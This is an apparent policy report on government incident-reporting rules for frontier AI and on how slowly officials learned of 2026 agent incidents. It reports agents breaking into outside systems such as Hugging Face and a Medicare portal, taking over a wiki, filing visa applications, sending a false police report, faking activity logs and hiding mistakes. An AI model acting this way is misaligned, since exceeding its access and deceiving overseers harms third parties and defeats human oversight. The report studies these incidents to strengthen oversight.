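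Congress has not replaced it, but state laws have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes more detailed duties on developers than any other American law now in effect. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

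The 15-day duty covers only critical safety incidents, which are defined narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout disclosed by the end of November had clearly met this standard.

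SB 53 also imposes a less noticed duty that applies before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer writes its own summary, so the quality depends on its candour, but the duty is the closest any American law in force comes to requiring a regular report on internal use.

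New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that the two laws use essentially the same definition as California.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model crossing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the Code of Practice accept specific deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They also give the AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they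 put it on the European market.

The definition of a serious incident is again the weak point. The AI Act lists death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July breach.

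| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023 to January 2025) | Planned or ongoing training above 10²⁶ operations | Ongoing; draft rule proposed quarterly reports | Commerce Department | Revoked |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in urgent cases | Most losses of control count only if someone is hurt |
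| California SB 53, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or a schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | A summary in the developer's own words |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same narrow definition |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State officials | Same narrow definition |
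| EU AI Act, large models | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will | European Commission | Reveals size, and little about danger |
| EU AI Act and Code, incidents | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Disputed definition; near-misses left out |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incident or near-miss | None | CAISSI and the NSA | Voluntary |
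| Super Intelligence Force's planned system | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | "Immediately" | Federal officials | No published procedure or penalty |

The deadlines for reporting incidents start when a developer discovers one, which can be long after it happened. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent its false murder report in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October, according to Hoefer. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 72-hour rule would have saved a few days at most. A government that wants early warning also has to care about how well companies monitor their agents and how long they keep the logs.

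California's emergency office receives incident reports, but it has no power to stop a model and can choose whether to pass the reports to the federal government. A president could therefore learn of an incident from the newspapers weeks after a state official received a report of it.

Governments have also set up voluntary channels. Under the Hiroshima Process framework, backed by the G7 group of rich democracies, companies describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026). These descriptions may help a government compare companies' general practices, but the framework was not designed to alert a minister to a particular model or incident.

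### What the October guidance adds

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten key practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISSI. CISA helps to protect the country's networks and infrastructure. The practices follow an incident from beginning to end, as summarised by the National Law Review:

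1. *Prepare.* Developers give agents as little access as possible, plan how to shut them down and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They assess the risks of a run before starting it, and begin only if the organisation's leadership accepts them.
2. *Detect.* Staff monitor the model, its software, the computers and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring logs. They plant "canaries", or tripwires, to catch an agent that has left its permitted area.
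3. *Respond.* The developer stops the affected agents, pauses similar ones and preserves the evidence, including model weights and records of the agents' reasoning. People check the key facts, with help from models outside the family that caused the incident.
4. *Recover.* Nobody restarts the work until tests show that the improved controls would have caught the incident. If it happened in training, the developer has to avoid rewarding the bad behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.
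5. *Report.* The developer tells anyone whose systems the agent compromised and meets its legal duties. It then voluntarily shares details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA.

The guidance covers more than hacking. Its examples of control incidents include an agent moving physical machinery without authority, making financial transactions or contacting outsiders. It asks developers to explain both what an agent broke into and why it acted as it did.

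That explanation could be the most useful part for a leader. A report that an agent entered a company's servers might describe an ordinary security failure. If the report also showed that the agent had worked around three controls to get in, an official would have more reason to question the company's internal use of the model.

The guidance has no legal force of its own. An article in the National Law Review predicts that it will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, so a court might eventually penalise a company that ignored it. The article also advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to protect legal privilege. If companies do this, officials might never see some of the best accounts of what went wrong.

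The October guidance goes beyond existing law mainly by covering near-misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to identify which agent was responsible, and rules on the data developers must preserve. The guidance covers some of the same ground, but compliance is voluntary.

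Reporting near-misses could overwhelm officials. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, ranging from attempts to bypass guardrails to hijacked websites, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, which cites Axios. Even 10,000 reports would take ten officials about 100 working days if each official read ten a day. A workable rule would need severity grades, with prompt reports for the most serious cases and a periodic count of the rest. Slides from a NIST workshop in May distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). Minor near-misses probably belong in information sharing.

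### The planned federal reporting system

The Super Intelligence Force took a firmer tone than the guidance. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force declared that all AI companies had a national security obligation to report incidents to the government. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The Force did not say how it would enforce the obligation or what the penalties were, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

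The task force's recommendations are due in mid-February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems. The system would therefore cover attacks by outsiders that the October guidance does not treat as control incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its 15 October meeting, but Clayton said two days later that it was considering mandatory reporting.

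By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Accord's 3 December timetable, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), includes no date for any report to the government.

Accounts of the November meeting differ on how officials would encourage companies to report incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, reports that task force officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences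 AI attacks have overwhelmed. The first version would make it safer for a developer to admit what its own agent had done, while the second would help the agent's victims, so officials would hear about a developer's failures only after they had harmed someone else.

Developers want protection because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report to show what the company knew and when, as Hoefer points out. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give limited legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

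Aviation offers a precedent for confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have reported close calls to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar arrangement for AI could protect reports of near-misses without protecting companies from claims by people their AI agents had harmed.

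### Disclosing how much research AI does

No existing rule requires developers to report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes one. The proposed rule would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

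The proposal is modeled on company reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Publicly traded American companies file results every quarter and report major events in between, usually within four business days. Under ARI's plan, developers would file quarterly reports on the automation of their AI research and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

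The main figure would be the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work in each of several research categories. ARI prefers this measure because an auditor can check it against the company's computing records. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many researchers' worth of work the AI had done, but only to supplement this figure.

ARI also wants to know whether people still supervise the work. Each filing would state how much of the AI's output staff had examined and would assess oversight against four conditions:

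- People can step in, and do, before the AI's work enters the wider research process.
- The volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to check each separate action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- Review procedures keep people in control of the AI's decisions.

The second condition would be hard to meet for a company like Anthropic, whose staff read only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. Under ARI's form, a company would have to state how much it relied on automated monitors instead of staff.

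ARI gives three reasons for singling out this subject. Automated research could speed up every other danger, including work on weapons and hacking. Human supervision tends to shrink as automation grows, so the rules need to be in place early. And the filings would provide evidence on whether AI systems that improve AI will cause runaway progress or stall, which researchers still dispute.

Quarterly filings would have been frequent enough to catch the recent change at Anthropic. Officials would have seen about two between February and August 2026, as the share of research led by Claude rose to 26 per cent. They now have to compare Anthropic's measure with OpenAI's count of agent working days, and neither can be converted into the other.

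The proposed measure also has weaknesses. Computing power is a poor guide to an agent's importance, because an agent could use very little while choosing which experiments to run or deciding how to train the next model. The regulator would still have to define a "material change", and companies would lobby for a high bar. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets but leave outsiders to rely on an aggregated annual report and short public summaries about safety and oversight. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but investigators would have to prove what the company knew.

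ARI tries to reduce the incentive to hide bad news by promising that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But a filing could still reveal that a company had broken its own safety rules, which might lead to other action.

In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that an ARI framework of this kind would give Washington a closer view while the Super Intelligence Force was shaping its relationship with developers. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, supports the idea. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, it asks Congress to pass transparency legislation covering how companies manage the risks of automated research.

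### How risk estimates change on the way up

Even accurate information can change as it passes up through an organisation. A well-known example is the US space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

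Feynman later described collecting some of the figures at a meeting, where he asked three engineers and their manager to write down, on separate pieces of paper, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer than the managers'. Feynman suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming or believed their own figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. An AI company that is selling shares or competing for government contracts could have either problem.

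The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that engineers at the company supplying the booster rockets had at first advised against it because of the cold. The company's managers had reversed that advice the night before the launch. Hot gas had also damaged the boosters' rubber seals on previous flights, but because those shuttles returned safely, NASA came to accept the damage. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. A minister who hears that dozens of AI agents have escaped without causing serious harm should be careful not to conclude that such escapes are acceptable.

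The comparison with AI is limited because rocket engineers knew how often earlier rockets had failed, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count. A researcher's estimate of 1 in 10 is therefore a judgement, and junior staff can be wrong in either direction. Some may also believe in their company's mission so strongly that they understate its dangers. The sounder lesson from the shuttle is that a leader who receives a single agreed figure cannot see the disagreement behind it.

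Leaders can therefore ask for the range of estimates, who gave the highest and lowest, and what evidence would change those people's minds. They could also use Feynman's method and have an outsider poll the people closest to a model, keeping their answers anonymous. SB 53 partly supports this by protecting employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. No rule in force requires a developer to tell the government what its staff disagreed about.

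Removing a link from the chain would also help. The Institute for Progress wants CAISSI to have at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly. Amodei's November proposals include independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", who could hear dissent first-hand. Neither change would help if a message got stuck inside government. OpenAI's notice about Medicare took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

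### What would settle the dispute

An audit of the eight kinds of information against the rules now in force would answer part of the question. This is how they compared in early December 2026:

| Information | What the rules provide | In time for the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | EU notice of models above 10²⁵ operations; nothing federal in the United States | Partly in Europe |
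| Dangerous capabilities | Safety reports to the AI Office when a model enters the EU market; public reports under SB 53 at release; voluntary early access for US agencies | Often too late to restrict internal use |
| Share of research done by AI | Nothing specific | No |
| What agents can access | Nothing specific; SB 53's internal-use summaries may mention it | Rarely |
| Security of model weights | Published safety frameworks under SB 53; security commitments under the EU Code | Only in general terms |
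| Incidents and near-misses | State and EU duties for serious harm; voluntary reports for the rest | Usually only after harm |
| Developer's risk estimate and staff dissent | SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk; whistleblower protection | Estimate partly; dissent only if someone speaks up |
| Rivals' progress | No reporting rule could provide it; intelligence agencies have to | Unknown to the public |

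No rule fully provides any of the eight. This supports the critics, but only on published rules. The administration can answer that companies tell officials much more in confidence, when CAISSI and the NSA test their models or when executives meet the task force. Outsiders cannot check this, but it could well be true of some companies and models.

A better audit would follow real decisions. An investigator with security clearance, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, could take ten decisions from 2026, such as a company's choice to resume training or release a model, and record what the company's engineers, its executives, officials and the president each knew, and when. If leaders usually had the facts in time, the case for a reporting law would rest mainly on the chance that companies might become less open later. If they usually did not, voluntary dialogue would have failed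 at its purpose of keeping leaders informed.

Such a record exists in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator's request. They show how the Medicare warning moved through the bureaucracy day by day.

Clayton could also run a quicker test without any new law. He could choose one unreleased model, ask his agencies the questions a president would need answered before restricting its use, and see how many they could answer within a day.

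## How soon governments learned of the 2026 incidents

Several control incidents of 2026 have public dates, so it is possible to check how quickly news of them reached governments. The check needs five facts about each case: when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, when officials heard, when the public heard, and whether any rule required a report. The cases are these:

- OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.
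- OpenAI agents turned DseWiki, a dormant German website for software developers, into a message board for themselves.
- OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, according to outside researchers.
- An OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.
- Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during testing.
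- An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website instead of a practice copy.
- An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.
- A Meta system entered outside organisations' systems without permission.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Officials knew | Public knew | Rule requiring a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July; first signs in late May | By 16 July from Hugging Face; by 23 July from OpenAI (EU) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | None in California; disputed in the EU |
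| German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Unclear | Unclear; accounts conflict | 4 September | None in California; disputed in the EU |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | By mid-September (EU), without a formal report | 11 September | Disputed in the EU |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | None apparent |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July | None in California; disputed in the EU |
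| Visa applications | May to August | Unclear | By early October | By 9 October | None apparent |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October | None apparent |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By early September | None in California |

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of these dates themselves. "Unclear" means accounts of the case give no date or conflicting dates. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports little about Meta's incident except that the company had publicised it by early September.

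### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. The company had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack. Law enforcement therefore heard from the victim first, before anyone could tell officers that a developer had lost control of its own agents.

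OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026) instead says that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI's version fits the other evidence better, because Hugging Face was still looking for the culprit on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its role only ten days after the break-in began.

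Public disclosure came just two days after the alert, but there had been signs of trouble inside OpenAI much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

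A reporting deadline could have started on any of these three dates. Under a rule covering near-misses, a report in late May would have reached officials about six weeks before the break-in. A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in. Neither report would necessarily have prevented anything, because OpenAI's own leaders had not understood the problem. Legislators would have to decide whether the deadline starts when an employee first sees something odd or when a manager understands what it means.

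### Incidents that outsiders uncovered

The public learned about the German wiki from four researchers, who published their findings on 4 September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

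A week later, independent security researchers reported the RubyGems case, saying OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how serious the case was.

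OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach after the victim had gone public and law enforcement was involved. It did not disclose the wiki incident until researchers exposed it. The wiki incident did much less damage, which may explain the difference, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a government that relied only on OpenAI's announcements would have missed the wiki incident.

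### Eighty-four days in Australia

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia). OpenAI did not notice at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, it searched billions of past agent runs for similar behaviour, and its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

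A law requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would therefore have moved the report up to about day 58. That would have helped, but most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and Services Australia's staff first saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September, a written submission for the responsible minister described the breach as having no regulatory implications. The country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach the next day, after someone in the minister's office suggested contacting it because "we will get asked when they were advised".

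The government caused some of the delay in telling the public. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. An agency has good reason to fix a weakness before disclosing it, and the portal was already offline by then. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches in late September.

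### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own models (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*). On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organizations during testing (Chan, Associated Press, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The earliest of these evaluations dated from April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had therefore missed a breach for as long as three months, then found and published all three within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

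The review apparently missed both the false murder report and the visa applications that Anthropic's model was still filing in August. The company disclosed the applications only in October. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported them to the government, and that the State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

In both of Anthropic's October cases, a model used an ordinary public form, which security software may not flag as an attack. The July review began with a hacking incident, so Anthropic may have searched mainly for hacking. This is a guess, but a regulator could ask the company what it searched for.

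### Why California received no report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a California legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach, the most serious incident of the summer, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53.

Mission Local attributes this to the law's short list of reportable events, such as death, injury, or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and happened during an evaluation. Legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm before they passed SB 53 in 2025. A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

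The deception category is less clear-cut. METR found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this one to test hacking. The law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials could say the faked logs did not. Their view is defensible, but a developer makes the same judgement first, in private, and files no report if it reaches the same conclusion.

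Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state can't easily tell, because a company that fails to report looks the same as one with nothing to report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an obvious interest in the claim, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, now call for a stronger SB 53. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats".

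### What the European Union heard

On 23 July the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The confirmation came two days after OpenAI's public statement and ten days before the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

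Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to send the notice. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

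The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Küsters' argument is strongest for the unreleased model that did most of the damage. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if that model was already on sale. European law should settle this question, because developers can easily lose control of a model before releasing it.

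News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the German wiki. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the Commission's AI Office. ABC Color, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE, quotes a Commission spokesman discussing the wiki on 7 September, who said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He would not say when. He may have been referring to the July notice about Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have filed a new report after the researchers published theirs. There is no public evidence that OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki before the researchers published.

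Euractiv also says that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. The outlet suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only the worst case.

By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to both companies about the summer's breaches because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The power to demand information can make up for weak reporting duties, but only if officials know enough to ask the right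 questions.

### Who investigated

Besides criticizing late reports, GovAI notes that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the developers themselves and the companies that agents had breached. In its view, current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports an incident, investigates it independently or uses the findings to make other developers safer. Even the EU, which received a notice, does not require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

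Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach, but only on OpenAI's terms. They published their report on 26 August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and OpenAI's response after 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed them.

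The investigation explained much about the agents' behaviour, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. This is probably the most important question for a leader deciding whether to trust the company with its next model. OpenAI has published some of the answer, including the late-May observation, and says it is still reviewing how it detected and handled the early signs.

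Besides independent investigations, GovAI wants the law to require developers to plan how to fix failures, with someone checking that they follow through. A government could model the investigator on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Investigations would slow developers' work and give more outsiders access to sensitive systems, so the threshold for a full investigation would have to be high.

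For now, officials have to seek the missing facts case by case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the breach. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

### How governments and OpenAI responded

Australia held OpenAI to account most publicly. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Labor MP Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable".

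Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would support this. Information Age reported in late November that the breach had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

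In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by warning against delayed notification, "inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stan reports. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible", he said.

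Because Anthropic had reported the visa applications itself, a harsh response could discourage the next company from reporting. The Force partly avoided this problem by criticising the delay rather than the report, but it did not say what counts as delay. Philadelphia police objected that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the false tip, though the company did not know about the tip for most of that time. If officials intend to punish slow detection as well as slow reporting, they need to tell developers how closely to monitor their agents.

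OpenAI responded by publishing its misalignment-reporting framework on 16 September. Misalignment here means that a model does something other than what people intended. With the framework, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still under development. Wheatley reports that agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes.

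If OpenAI had applied the longer of the framework's two disclosure deadlines, 12 business days, from 12 August, it would have publicly disclosed the Medicare breach by 28 August, 13 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the deadlines govern publication, so a government could still learn of a breach from the news. However, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had separately begun to notify affected parties immediately. A breach that needs a long investigation might also fall outside both deadlines, and the company decides which category applies.

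OpenAI did disclose at least one later incident quickly, reporting September's contact with an outside chatbot within five days, according to Press Trust of India. Scrutiny was intense that month, so OpenAI may not report future incidents as quickly.

### Which incidents come to light

The cases with public dates are a small and skewed sample. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents, and most of those cases have no public chronology. If OpenAI handled those cases faster than the dated ones, the public record makes it look slower than it was. Any cases that nobody has noticed would bias the record in the opposite direction, because governments have not learned of them at all.

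Incidents also tend to surface when they leave visible traces. Hugging Face had staff who could detect and reconstruct an attack, and the wiki kept a history of its edits. Services Australia noticed nothing in the 84 days before OpenAI wrote to it, and a small business or a town council would be even less likely to spot an intrusion. Leaders should assume that well-defended victims are overrepresented among known incidents.

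For the same reason, the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank developers. OpenAI accounts for half the cases listed here, but it has also been searching hard. ACS reports that OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but that is reassuring only if its search was as thorough as OpenAI's. A developer that kept few logs could truthfully report that it had found no incidents, which is a good reason for GovAI's proposal to specify what data companies must preserve.

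Voluntary disclosure partly worked. Hugging Face announced the breach first and OpenAI followed, which led Anthropic to look for similar breaches. OpenAI then searched its old records and found the Medicare case. No law clearly required any of these steps. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued in July that the breach showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. The later cases support this argument, because the disclosures depended on one capable victim choosing to speak publicly.

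A reporting law would have helped most with the wiki, if OpenAI knew of it long before September, and with the 29 days OpenAI took to email Services Australia. It would have done little to shorten the months that passed before developers noticed what their agents were doing. That would require closer monitoring and regular searches of old records, and OpenAI has promised some of both. Kwon said the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If OpenAI shared the full results with governments, including how long each incident went undetected, governments could measure the delay much better than they can from the few cases that reached the press.

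## What testing can tell a leader about loss of control

Tests are supposed to reveal a danger before it does harm, whereas incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. The Trump administration has built its review of the most capable models around a classified test of hacking ability. Critics doubt that any existing test, classified or public, is reliable enough to settle whether a company should be using a model that might escape its control.

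Part of the disagreement comes from confusing capability with propensity. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do without being asked, such as ignoring its limits to finish a task. Loss of control is most dangerous when a model is both capable of great damage and prone to exceeding its limits. The American process tests only one kind of capability and does not test propensity.

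### The classified process

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials.
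3. A developer may ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, even while the model is still under development.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the final decision on the threshold therefore rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order also has no procedure for responding to a bad result. Officials who found a model alarming could ask the company to wait, but they would need some other legal power to force a delay.

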